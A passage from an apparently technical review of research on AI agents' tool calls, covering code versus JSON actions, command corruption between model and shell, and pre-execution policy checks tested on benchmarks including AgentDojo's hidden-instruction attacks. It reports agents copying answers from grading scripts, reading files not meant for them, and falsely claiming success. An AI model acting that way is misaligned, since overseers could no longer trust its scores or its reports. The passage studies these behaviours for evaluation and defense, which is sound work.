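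The way the script reached Python may have contributed. In the main test, the model had to put its script inside a quoted shell command, which was itself an argument of a tool call. Tool calls usually travel as JSON, where a line break inside a string is written as `\n`, and the harness converts it back. A model that escapes the line break twice would produce this error. In the examples Patel and colleagues print from their additional tests, the model passes its Python to a tool without the shell command. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did much better in two of those tests, with perfect scores on parallel calls, but GPT-4.1 still failed on most chains of calls.

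The test allowed only one attempt, but in an ordinary agent the model could rewrite the script on its next turn, so this mistake would matter less than it does in the table.

### Chains, parallel calls and crowded prompts

Patel and colleagues ran three smaller tests on situations where code is supposed to help. The first had 52 tasks with chains of 2 to 20 calls, where each call needs a value derived from the one before. Code matched or beat JSON for only seven of the 14 models. With code instead of JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 80.8% to 96.2%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5% to 73.1% and GPT-4.1 from 98.1% to 40.4%. Haiku's drop contradicts the claim in the paper's analysis that all five Anthropic models did at least as well with code in every smaller test. The paper reports an 18.8-point advantage for code on chains of 12 or more calls, but this figure is based on few tasks,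 since only 17 of the 52 chains have six or more calls. Code was faster for 13 of the 14 models because a script needs only one model response for the whole chain.

The second test asked for 7 to 48 independent calls at once, such as looking up the population of each country on a list. Code matched or beat JSON in 13 models, but ten of these results were ties at 100%. GPT-5 gained the most, from 71.9% to 96.9%, because with JSON it started omitting calls when a task needed more than 13. The researchers then raised the number of calls for Claude Sonnet 5. With JSON, it made every call in tasks of up to 70 calls, but completed only 75% of the tasks with 72 calls and none with 100. It completed all of these tasks with code. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 calls with JSON, so the limit comes from particular models or their interfaces, not from JSON itself.

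In the main test, by contrast, code scored 14.1 points lower than JSON on parallel calls. The line-break failure accounts for part of this gap. The kind of parallel call may also matter, because a loop is better suited to calling one function for each country in a list than to calling several different functions.

The third test added irrelevant functions to the prompt, up to a total of 128 functions. Average accuracy fell from 83.6% to 81.3% with JSON and rose from 72.6% to 78.1% with code. Patel and colleagues present these changes as evidence that code is robust, but code was still less accurate than JSON with the longer prompt. Nearly all of the improvement with code came from the three models with the line-break problem. For the other 11 models, the extra functions changed accuracy with code by less than one point on average. The researchers suggest that the longer prompt helped some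 models find the right function. It is at least as likely that more of their scripts happened to parse, but the published results aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

### What a score on stub functions leaves out

Stubs have no side effects, and the benchmark counts every failure as one failed entry, whether the call would have stopped with an error or deleted the wrong database. GPT-4o failed on 45% of entries with code and 18% with JSON. Many of the code failures were scripts that did nothing. The JSON failures were missing calls or calls with the wrong function or arguments, and some of the wrong calls would probably have run on a real server. Code could therefore be safer than JSON for this model despite its lower score, but the benchmark results don't show whether it is.

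The stubs also return no information that the model could use. In one chaining task, the model has to compute the circumference of a circle with radius 7 and use it as the side of a square. The script calls the circle function, ignores the reply, calculates 2 × π × 7 itself and passes 43.98 to the square function. This works because the model knows the formula, but an agent that must find and delete the oldest database on a server cannot calculate the database's name in advance. The test therefore measures whether a model can write a long series of correct calls, but not whether it can write a script that handles results it has not yet seen.

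The stubs have no state that could change, so whether an action is applicable never comes up. Authorisation matters only in that the arguments must match the request. No entry contains a working function that the agent isn't permitted to use.

### Tools that return real results

Several other comparisons from 2026 use simulated services whose stored data changes when the agent acts. For *E-Bench*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026) built databases for a game, a music service and a meeting planner, and wrote 323 tasks that require changes to them. A task succeeds only if the final database matches the correct one exactly, so putting one meeting in the wrong room fails the task. The researchers ran 11 models with ordinary tool calls, then again with an additional tool that runs Python and can call the same functions.

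All 11 models improved when they could also write code. Average success rose from 54.6% to 63.9%, while the number of tool calls per task fell from about 60 to 16 and the number of turns from 15 to 10. The gains were largest on tasks that require filtering or collecting many records, and smallest on tasks that depend on an exact threshold or limit. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved only 69% of the tasks in all three of its attempts. Because the ordinary tools remained available, these results support offering code alongside single calls, but provide less evidence on whether code can replace them.

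*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) shows how much a model must know in advance. The study tested three open models on 119 tasks with 42 simulated tools, connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents access to tools. In the code version, the agent could also search for tools instead of having them all listed in the prompt, so the comparison changes two things at once. Rai repeated the comparison without descriptions of what each tool returns.

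| Model | Single JSON calls (% solved) | Code, with return values described (% solved) | Code, without the descriptions (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6 | 89.1 | 66.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1 | 55.5 | 16.0 |

Without the descriptions, two of the three models did worse with code than with JSON, probably because a script has to use a result before the model has seen it. To sort databases by the date of their last use, for instance, the script must name the field that holds this date. With single calls, the model finds the name in the first reply. This problem cannot show up with stubs that only repeat their arguments. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand and refined them on similar tasks, so automatically generated ones may help less.

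*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) found similar trade-offs when it compared scripts with single calls on 34 tasks, using GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-4.1. Agents making single calls often took dozens of turns, while most scripts finished in one, and the results were usually of similar quality. On some tasks involving three servers, however, the script lacked a branch for a case that arose, while the agent making single calls could recover by trying something else.

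When the number of steps is limited, this difference in turns can decide whether a run succeeds. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) generated training examples for agents in both JSON and Python and discarded the failed runs. Agents had run out of steps in 25.76% of the discarded JSON runs, compared with 0.02% of the discarded Python runs. These are shares of the failures, so they do not show which form failed more often.

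On programming tasks the form seems to matter less. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, cited by Patel and colleagues, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with either their usual tools or a single tool for running code. On 93 computing tasks and 100 repairs to existing software, the share of solved tasks differed by less than three points for both agents. The single tool cut costs by about 20% for Codex on repairs and about 25% for Claude Code on computing tasks, and the other two differences in cost were not statistically significant. The usual tools included a shell, so the agents could run code in both setups. The experiment therefore measures the effect of removing the other tools and does not directly compare code with JSON.

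*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of tools on simulated office work, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Scripts that could call only a fixed list of tools scored 3.5 points higher than single calls on one benchmark and 1.5 points lower on the other, where the difference was not significant. On the first benchmark, 65.2% of the scripts and 93.3% of the single calls reported success. These rates are not directly comparable, because a script can fail at any of its several calls.

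Agents with only a shell, which accepts any command, did best, scoring 24.6 and 6.2 points higher than agents with single calls. But a shell also reaches files and services for which the list has no tool, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the form of the action. During development, Mak et al. found that agents with a shell sometimes copied answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, or read the files behind a simulated colleague instead of asking the colleague. The commands were valid and the files existed, but the task did not call for opening them. Before the runs they report, the researchers blocked access to the grading scripts and encrypted the simulated colleagues' files, because a score based on the final answer could have counted these shortcuts as successes.

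## Measurements of how a call changes before it runs

The format experiments score either the call a model writes or the state its actions leave behind. Both methods, like direct execution, assume that the environment ran the call as written. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, tested this assumption on recorded sessions of Claude Code and Codex. The lead author is Boyang Yang, and a different group wrote the 2024 survey.

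### Five stages between the model and the program

The paper's central term is intent-execution correspondence, which a call has if the action that runs is the one the call denotes under the tool's description. "Intent" here means the call as the model wrote it, whatever the user wanted. If the model writes `delete_database(name="test_2026")` by mistake and the server deletes `test_2026`, the correspondence is still perfect. Text that the model wrote incorrectly, such as GPT-4o's scripts with `\n` in place of line breaks, counts as the model's error.

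A shell command passes through five stages, which the paper calls hops, on its way to a program. At each stage, one piece of software writes the call out and another reads it. For example, to print the word "test" with JavaScript, an agent on Windows might write `node -e 'console.log("test")'` for the shell PowerShell 5.1.

| Stage | What happens there | The JavaScript afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tool serialisation | The harness packs the call's arguments as data, usually JSON | `console.log("test")` |
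| Host wrapper | The harness's launching code passes the command to a shell, often with text of its own around it | `console.log("test")` |
| Shell parse | PowerShell splits the command into a program, `node`, and its arguments | `console.log("test")` |
| Process interface | PowerShell joins the arguments into one line without protecting the inner quotes, and `node` takes these for delimiters and removes them | `console.log(test)` |
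| Target parser | The JavaScript engine reads the code | `console.log(test)` |

Without quotes, `test` is a variable name. The engine usually finds no such variable and reports an error, which makes it look as if the model forgot the quotes.

Boyang Yang and colleagues describe three more ways a stage can alter a call. It can expand text that should have stayed literal, as an interactive Bash shell does with `!x` inside double quotes. It can cut text off, as Git Bash, the version of Bash that comes with Git for Windows, does with quoted arguments at about 8,000 characters. Git Bash also merges pairs of backslashes. Finally, a stage can drop or split an argument. If *a* is the intended action and rᵢ is the action the receiver at stage *i* reads, the first fault is at the smallest *i* where rᵢ ≠ *a*.

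### Observing a stage without running the call

The researchers could not safely rerun recorded calls, since some might delete files or send data. They kept each harness's way of launching a command and replaced only the program that would have carried it out with a "witness", which reports what it received and does nothing else. Before running a command, Bash reads the file named in the variable `BASH_ENV`, so they put a witness in that file to report the command and stop before it ran. For programs started from PowerShell, they substituted a small program that reports its list of arguments.

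The researchers then had to decide whether the received call still meant the same thing. They ran the original and received texts through the receiver's own parser and compared the results. Only that parser can settle the question, because what a command does depends on how its receiver parses it. Comparing the texts character by character gives false alarms, since Bash parses `"a\b"` and `"a\\b"` as the same word. On 115 pairs of texts that two people had labelled, the parser method matched the labels every time. Character-by-character comparison reported a change in 15 of the 35 pairs whose meaning had stayed the same.

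### How often calls changed

The main corpus holds 47,828 shell calls from 261 Claude Code and Codex sessions, run on Windows by six developers at one company over 11 weeks. Most of these calls are short and simple. Boyang Yang and colleagues replayed the 11,982 "exposed" calls, which have features that the path might alter. A Bash call is exposed if it contains a pair of backslashes, at least 1,000 characters, or a heredoc (a block of text embedded in a command).

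| Calls | Changed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed calls through Claude Code's Bash tool | 902 | 7,491 | 12.0% |
| Exposed calls through PowerShell | 297 | 4,491 | 6.6% |
| All exposed calls | 1,199 | 11,982 | 10.0% |
| All recorded calls | at least 1,199 | 47,828 | at least 2.5% |

The 12.0% in the paper's abstract applies to calls that contain code, escape sequences or long text. The share of all recorded calls is much smaller, though the replay used the shortest wrapper each harness generates, and longer wrappers damaged additional calls.

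Git Bash merged the backslashes in 663 calls that ran before the researchers installed their repair. Of these, 535 (80.7%) ran the wrong action without returning an error. The paper does not report how much damage this caused. A lost backslash may break a search pattern or write a wrong character into a file, and some of the results may not have mattered.

In a separate test of such a failure, thirteen models had to save a change in Git with a message that contained quotation marks. Their commands were launched in a way that removes quotation marks. All the models wrote a correct command, but only one of 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent wrongly claimed to have succeeded.

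Six developers at one company are a small sample for estimating a general rate. In sessions from two outside developers, 7 of 657 exposed calls changed, or about 1%. The rate also depends on the operating system. On Linux, four harnesses that pass the command to the shell as a single argument delivered all 1,779 tested calls intact, and 161,214 Codex calls from the outside developers also arrived intact. The Linux harnesses that altered commands were the ones that processed them first. OpenHands escapes special characters, SWE-ReX splits a command and rejoins the parts with semicolons, and Terminus-2 types it into an interactive shell.

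JSON tool calls can also change before they run. One MCP server for fetching web pages turned a backslash in an address into a slash. Another, for databases, described a table that did not exist when the real table's name needed quotes. Both reported success.

### The effect of a single extra parser

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QuoteBench*, isolated one such stage in a controlled experiment. They gave models 56 small Bash tasks, such as writing an exact line of text to a file, and checked the final state of the files. They then ran the same replies inside a second shell command, `bash -c "…"`, without escaping anything, so a double quote in the model's command ended the outer string too early. Commands sent to a remote machine often pass through a similar layer, and a test with a real remote-login program gave almost the same results.

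All eight model configurations lost between 55.4 and 73.2 percentage points. Since the replies were identical, the extra parser alone accounts for the loss. Escaping the command correctly, or putting it in a temporary file, eliminated the loss. Between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failing runs ended with the exit code for success. Embedding the replies carelessly in JSON caused a similar loss, which a correct JSON encoder avoided.

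A model can compensate for a second shell if its prompt describes it. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.6% of the tasks directly and 30.4% through the second shell. With a one-sentence description of that shell in its prompt, it wrote different commands and solved 91.1%. Those commands solved only 55.4% when run directly. Six of the eight configurations improved with the description, but Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did not.

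The experiment gives little evidence of how often such layers occur in practice, because Li and colleagues added the faulty one on purpose and chose difficult text for most of the tasks. It does show that an evaluator who measures 94.6% on one path cannot assume a similar score on another. Boyang Yang and colleagues also found that the ranking of two older models reversed on tasks with chains of calls. Out of 135 chains, Qwen2.5-72B was 29 ahead of Hermes-3 when both made direct JSON calls, but two or three behind on the two PowerShell launches. Comparisons of code and JSON have the same weakness if the two forms reach their programs by different paths.

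### Blaming the model for the path's errors

A transcript records the call the agent sent and the result that came back, but not what the stages in between received, so a person or model reading it tends to blame the agent for a failure. In the company's sessions, 426 calls failed with a Bash or Python parse error. According to the witnesses, 306 of these were valid when the model wrote them. The agent saw each of these 306 as an error in its own text. It recovered from 162 by retrying, gave up on 30 after retries, and did not retry the other 114.

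To test whether transcripts are enough to find the cause, the researchers had two people label a sample of failures. The two agreed on 102, of which the path had caused 56. A published method that has a language model judge the whole transcript at once attributed 97 of the 102 (95.1%) to the agent's model. This figure comes from only one of three transcript-based methods, though Boyang Yang and colleagues present it as the result of judging from transcripts in general. The other two methods, which read the transcript in parts, attributed to the path about half of the failures it had caused and 43% of those it had not, which is hardly better than guessing. All three used Qwen2.5-72B. A newer model might do better, but it would still lack the information missing from the transcripts. The researchers' own method, which uses the witnesses, correctly attributed 54 of the 56 failures to the path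 and wrongly attributed one other failure to it.

Errors can also arise before the first of the five stages, when the software that runs the model looks for a call in the model's output. The 2024 survey's phrase "directly parsed" leaves out this step. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) reports that with the parser listed in its documentation, the software recognised none of the calls that Qwen2.5-Coder wrote. With another parser and a matching template, it recognised 196 of 200. When the parser doesn't match the format of the model's calls, the software can return a success code with an empty list of calls, as it would if the model had written no call.

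*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a server whose parser attached a stray formatting marker to a tool's name. The harness rejected the name, and the model treated the error as its own mistake. Retrying such errors before they reached the model raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 42% to 64.64%. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (2026) describes a harness that saved the server's refusal as an ordinary model message, so later analysis counted the model as having made no call.

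Bug reports cover these problems more broadly but less exactly. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) classified 3,864 reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and placed 963 (25.0%) in the part of the tool that executes and monitors commands. That percentage describes where the bugs appeared, although Boyang Yang and colleagues cite it as the share of problems with command execution. Errors in building, parsing or running commands were the root cause of only 262 reports (6.8%), including those where the tool failed to control a process.

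The classification attributes 10.0% of the reports to the model's own behaviour. Neither share is a failure rate. Zhang and colleagues inferred each bug's location from the discussion without reproducing it, and they point out that users tend to report failures that block their work. Users are unlikely to report a silent change to a command, since they have to notice it first. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) finds that users who report problems between model and harness often ask for safeguards in the harness, while developers may attribute the fault to the model.

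### Delivering the call intact or refusing it

Boyang Yang and colleagues also built a repair called INTACT, which delivers the call in a form that the faulty stage cannot alter. For Claude Code's Bash tool, it writes the command to a file and has the shell run the file, so the wrapper handles only a file name. Elsewhere it encodes the whole command, and the wrapper passes the encoded text on without interpreting it. Adding more quotes to a command usually only moves the problem to the next parser.

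PowerShell 5.1 has no such protected channel for a program's arguments, so INTACT escapes quotes according to the receiving program's rules. It turns `console.log("test")` into `console.log(\"test\")`, which `node` reads as the original text. If no method works, INTACT refuses the call and reports what did not run. The older Windows shell `cmd.exe`, for example, ends a command at its first line break. In Qwen Code, which uses that shell, 30 of 31 multi-line commands had run as an empty program.

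The researchers tested the repair on pairs of tasks that differed in one piece of text, which was harmless in one version and likely to trigger a change in the other. They collected the pairs in which an agent had solved the harmless version and failed the other, then replayed the agent's recorded actions with the faulty stage repaired. Of the 173 such pairs with a changed call, 137 (79.2%) now passed. In 22 of the 36 that still failed, the agent had failed at an action that no stage had altered, and in 12 it had given up after a misleading error. None of the 187 pairs without a changed call passed after the repair, which is good evidence that the repair affects only the path.

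On one PowerShell launch, the wrapper and the process interface both altered calls, and together they caused 69 failures. Repairing only the process interface recovered none, because the wrapper had already removed the quotes. Repairing only the wrapper recovered 31 and made the other 38 failures visible. Repairing both recovered all 69. A developer who stopped after repairing the wrapper could easily have blamed the model for the rest.

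Telling the models about the path worked less well than in QuoteBench. When the prompt described the path, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score fell from 50 to 36, partly because the model began joining commands with an operator that PowerShell 5.1 rejects. The researchers conclude that an agent cannot repair the path from inside. That seems too strong, because GPT-5.6 Sol adapted well, but a harness that has to work with many models can't rely on them to adapt.

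### A grounding layer as a further stage

Without a grounding layer, a call still goes through several translations, in the wrapper, the shell and the process interface. A grounding layer adds another translation before these. The layer can select the wrong action, as the matching step of Huang and colleagues sometimes did. It can also select the right action but write it in a form that the next stage misinterprets. OpenHands damaged commands when it escaped them, presumably to protect them.

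INTACT, however, is also a translation step, and it reduced errors. Unlike the 2022 layers, it keeps the model's choice of action and changes only how the call is sent. Its designers measured what each receiver reads, and it refuses calls that it cannot deliver. The designer of a grounding layer could run the same test by recording which name the `delete_database` function receives.

Where a pre-execution check runs matters for the same reason. Suppose an agent calls a clean-up script with the option `--keep "shop test_2026"`, and a later stage removes the quotes. The script may then take only `shop` as the value to keep and delete `test_2026`. A check on the model's original text will approve the command because that text is correct. In QuoteBench, a standard program for finding mistakes in shell scripts flagged only 34.6% of the commands that failed solely because of the extra parser.

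If INTACT repairs a call by replacing its command with an instruction to run a file, a permission rule applied only to the replacement can't check what the file does. Boyang Yang and colleagues therefore let Claude Code apply its permission rules to the original command, which the repair delivers unchanged.

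## Experiments that add a check before each action

A tool call can arrive intact and still break a rule. If the tool doesn't check for that rule, the call succeeds without an error. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) measured how often this happens with a customer-service agent, and how much it helps to check each change before the tool makes it.

The experiments used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a customer played by a second language model. The agent receives the airline's policy as text and has tools for reading and changing a database of bookings. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state.

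### Tools that accept forbidden changes

The tool `cancel_reservation` checks that a reservation exists and then sets its status to cancelled. The airline's policy allows cancellation only under certain conditions, which appear in the model's instructions but not in the tool's code. Reddy and colleagues call such a tool policy-permissive, meaning that it runs any valid call, even if the policy forbids the result. It rejects calls that are not well-formed or not resolvable, but leaves applicability and authorisation to the model.

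With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning the final state was wrong but there was no tool error. Silent failures include both cases where the agent broke a rule and cases where it changed the wrong booking.

The remedy is a pre-execution check, which the researchers call a gate and define as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

The function is ordinary code. It calls no language model, cannot change the database, and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. If it rejects a call, the harness skips the call and sends the model the reason in place of a result, so the model can try something else. If the function crashes, the harness lets the call through.

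Suppose a passenger bought an uninsured economy ticket three days ago but tells the agent that he booked it a few hours ago. The policy lets passengers cancel within 24 hours of booking, so, based on this claim, the model writes `cancel_reservation(reservation_id="R7")`. The check looks up R7 in the database. Having flown any part of the trip would rule out cancellation, but the passenger hasn't flown yet. However, the booking is more than 24 hours old, the cabin is not business class, the airline has not cancelled the flight, and there is no insurance, so the check rejects the call. One task in the benchmark is similar, with a customer who lies about a time. Agents with the check solved it in all 16 runs, and agents without it solved it in at most 1 of 16.

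### The gain in completed tasks

Reddy and colleagues wrote four such checks, for cancellations, baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent had not yet read. They ran all 50 tasks five times with the checks and five times without. The success rate rose from 29.6% without the checks to 42.0% with them, a gain of 12.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). When they repeated the experiment with new random seeds and 15 runs per task, the gain was 12.3 points. The checks also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it solved in all five runs from 8.0% to 26.0%.

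A check can only change a run in which it rejects something. At least one check fired on 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on these rose by 19.2 points. On the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points. Weighting each group by its share of the tasks gives the overall gain:

(26/50) × 19.2 + (24/50) × 5.0 = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4

The checks cannot have caused the 2.4-point difference, because every call on those 24 tasks ran as it would have without them. The confidence interval for that group includes zero, so the difference is probably due to chance. The best estimate of the checks' contribution is therefore about 10 points.

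The checks also left most silent failures in place. Without checks, 176 of the 250 runs failed. If 78% of those failures were silent, about 137 runs failed silently, but the checks added only 31 successes. Some wrong changes presumably broke none of the four rules. In other runs, the agent failed even after a check correctly rejected an action. On one task, the same check kept rejecting the agent's actions, and the agent failed all five times.

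GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, so it matters whether stronger models also benefit. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat this test, and the confidence interval for the gain extends down to 0.4 points. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They ran GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks with their own rules and a different simulated customer, and success rose from 63.0% to 77.5%. In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 78.5% to 86.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

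These three models gained 6.8 points on average, again from the tasks where the system blocked something. The system did so in 33 of the 150 combinations of task and model. Success in those rose by 31.1 points, which accounts for the full average gain (33/150 × 31.1 ≈ 6.8).

### How often the checks were right

Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with the benchmark's correct solution and counted the rejection as right if the solution did not contain the call. They included a fifth check, on basic economy tickets, that was not part of the main experiment. They also removed each of the five checks in turn.

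| Check | Calls rejected | Rightly rejected | Change in success after removing the check, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 (83%) | +6 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 |

The baggage check was deterministic code, but 40 of the 42 calls it blocked were correct and should have been allowed. An incorrectly encoded rule fails the same way every time, but a developer can find the mistake by reviewing the rejected calls, as the researchers did here.

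Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation check accounts for almost the whole gain, but the last column only weakly supports this. Removing that check lowered success by two points, far less than twelve, and removing the check on passenger numbers, which never blocked a correct call, raised success by four. Differences of this size could easily be noise. The perfect record over 161 rejections is much firmer evidence, although the researchers wrote and tested the checks on the same set of tasks.

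### Two tests where checks had little to do

If the explanation is right, checks should help much less when the tools already enforce the rules, as they do in the retail tasks of τ²-bench. The shop's cancellation tool, for example, returns an error if an order is no longer pending. On eight retail tasks, adding checks changed the number of successful runs from 40 to 37 out of 64. The difference is within chance, but Reddy and colleagues traced most of it to a bug in one of their checks, which blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. Palumbo and colleagues found a similar contrast with all 114 retail tasks, where their rules raised average success by only 1.1 points.

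The second test used 200 multi-turn entries from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. Here the check only verified that each call matched an existing function, and it never flagged a call. The success rate was 52.5% without the check and 51.0% with it. The agents' mistakes were mostly calls in the wrong order or calls that left the wrong state behind, and bad calls usually returned an error anyway.

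Both results suggest putting a rule inside the tool where possible. A separate check is useful when the agent's developer can't change the tool, or when the rule depends on information the tool doesn't have.

### Who writes the rules

Writing checks by hand takes time, and the airline has only a few tools. Other research systems differ mainly in who writes the rules and what information a rule can use. *AgentSpec* (2025), an early example by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, gives developers a small language for writing rules. Each rule has a trigger, such as a payment, a condition, such as an amount above a limit, and a response, such as asking the user to confirm. They applied it to agents that run code, control robots and drive cars.

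The system of Palumbo and colleagues, called FORGE, also takes the agent's history into account. It records every message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced each one. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language for databases. One of them is

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

This rule blocks an action if it sends something outside the organisation and depends on both untrusted text and secret data. A check with access only to the call and the database could not distinguish an email that summarises a public report from one that copies a secret file. Developers can write the rules themselves or have a language model translate them from English, but a translated rule is not guaranteed to match the original.

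*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draft the rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and past attacks. A program called a solver then searches systematically for a situation that the rules would allow but a stated safety condition forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Administrators review the result before the system goes into use. The solver's proof covers only the stated conditions and assumes that the description of each situation is accurate. A language model supplies part of that description while the agent runs, for instance whether an address came from an untrusted email.

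A fixed set of rules cannot account for what a particular user wants. For example, an agent should send money if the user asked for a refund, but not if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. In the system described in *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model therefore writes new rules for each task before the agent reads any outside text that might contain an attack. If the user asks to refund whoever sent money last week, the rules can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list.

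This comes closer to testing whether the user asked for an action, but it doesn't resolve ambiguous requests. Given "remove the old test database", the model might write a rule that allows one deletion of a listed database whose name contains "test". The rule prevents the deletion of `shop` but allows the deletion of either `test_2024` or `test_2026`. Tiffany and colleagues describe the same problem with a request to reply to Bob when the inbox has emails from two people named Bob.

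*Think Before You Act* (2026) uses both code and a model to check each action. Before the agent starts, Claude Opus 4.6 turns the policy into Python functions and yes-or-no questions. The functions check facts recorded in the database. A second model, Kev, answers the questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for a cancellation, and gives a probability for each answer. Anthropic also uses a model-based check, a classifier, in its commercial product Claude Code.

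In a single run of the airline tasks with GPT-4.1, the code checks alone raised success from 50% to 68%, the questions alone raised it to 57%, and both together raised it to 72%. Across six models, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for four and fell for two. The system's gains were much larger on phone-support tasks, where it also stopped agents from giving up too early, but those gains disappeared when the researchers changed the model that played the customer.

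They also examined 101 incorrect calls from development runs, and 42 of them broke none of the compiled questions. The questions represent the airline's policy, and a call can comply with the policy without being what the customer asked for.

### A rejection or a second chance

When the check rejects an action, the agent gets another attempt and a hint about what went wrong. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that part of their gain may come from the hint, and they did not test whether stronger wording in the prompt would have worked as well.

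*Think Before You Act* tested whether a second look alone could explain the gains by sending every change back once, whether or not it was wrong. For GPT-4.1, this barely changed the share of tasks solved in all three runs (26% to 28%), while the real checks raised it to 40%. For gpt-oss-120b, sending everything back raised the share from 32% to 42%, as much as the real checks did. GPT-4.1's gain therefore depended on stopping the right calls, while gpt-oss-120b seems to have benefited simply from a second look.

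Reddy and colleagues' checks reject a forbidden call however often the agent repeats it. *Think Before You Act* sends a change back at most twice, then lets the next attempt through unchecked. This limits how long a mistaken check can delay the agent, but it can also let through a change that the check was right to reject, so it is a poor safeguard for deletions.

### What the checks cost

Three of the systems have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers hide instructions in tool outputs. The benchmark shows how many fewer ordinary tasks an agent completes when it has a defense against these attacks.

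| System | Who writes the rules | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the check | Successful attacks, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues, with GPT-4o | The researchers, in advance | 83.7% and 62.5% | 14.1% and 0.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | A model, with a solver and human review | 87.8% and 75.5% | 6.1% and 0% |
| Tiffany and colleagues, with four models | A model, anew for each task | 1 to 5 fewer out of 97 | 100% and 5–7%, if the attacker controls the agent |

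The last column mixes two kinds of measurement. The first two rows count attacks that worked on real agents, which often ignore planted instructions anyway. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already taken over the agent, then checked whether the rules would allow any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. This test is much harder, so their 5–7% doesn't mean weaker protection. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, the rules excluded only 65% of attacks under this assumption, because many of those attacks misuse tools the task needs.

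Tasks were lost largely because the check blocked legitimate actions. For example, Sapien's rules required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the hotel's name in the database was "London Luxury". The model that wrote the rule had never seen the database, because it is deliberately kept away from outside text.

Whether a false block ruins a task depends on whether the agent has another way to do it. On Toolathlon, agents got past 84% of Sapien's blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, blocks were rare (54 in 388 runs), but agents followed only 17 of them with a permitted call. Most of these blocks had stopped the one change the task required, such as an update to a payment, so the agent could only try the same change again or give up.

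Rules developed on one benchmark also transfer badly to another. When Zhang and colleagues applied their AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of ordinary tasks. It had completed 76.7% without any rules and 60% with rules developed for AgentDyn. When they applied the AgentDyn rules to AgentDojo, completion fell from 87.8% to 22.4%. Blocking nearly everything is an easy way to reach an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the completion rate for ordinary tasks.

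The agent also completed fewer tasks when people were removed from the process. When models wrote the rules without human review and with half of the training material, the agent completed 53% of ordinary tasks on AgentDyn with the best model's rules, and 28% and 32% with rules from the other two.

In both FORGE and Sapien, a typical fixed-rule check without a language model finishes in under a millisecond. Having a model write the rules for each task is slow. Sapien took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task to do this, longer than the agent took to complete the task. Kev's answers cost less than a fifth of a cent per airline task.

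### Why a script is harder to check

Nearly all of these results come from agents that make single calls. AgentDojo has no tool for running arbitrary code. Toolathlon has one, but Tiffany and colleagues removed it from every agent they tested, and required Sapien to restrict which shell commands an agent could run. They explain that the effect of a call such as `send_money(recipient, amount)` is clear from its arguments, while the argument of `run_python(source)` is a whole program. These results therefore provide little evidence of how well the best-tested checks work on the code actions that make direct execution attractive.

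One way to check a script is to inspect its text before it starts. But the text often lacks the arguments, as in the loop that deleted seven databases, and there is also a limit that no amount of analysis can remove. Suppose some procedure could look at any script and always say correctly whether it will delete `shop`. Take a program P that has nothing to do with databases and put it in front of the deletion:

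`run(P)`
`delete_database(name="shop")`

This script deletes `shop` only if P eventually finishes, so the procedure could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that. Any checker of whole scripts must therefore sometimes reject a harmless script, accept a harmful one, or fail to answer.

Agents' scripts are mostly short, and a time limit stops any that run too long, so this theorem is rarely the main obstacle in practice. The missing arguments are a bigger problem. An inspector can still enforce simple rules, such as rejecting any script that calls `delete_database` or contains a way of hiding such a call, but that rule also rejects scripts that would delete the right database.

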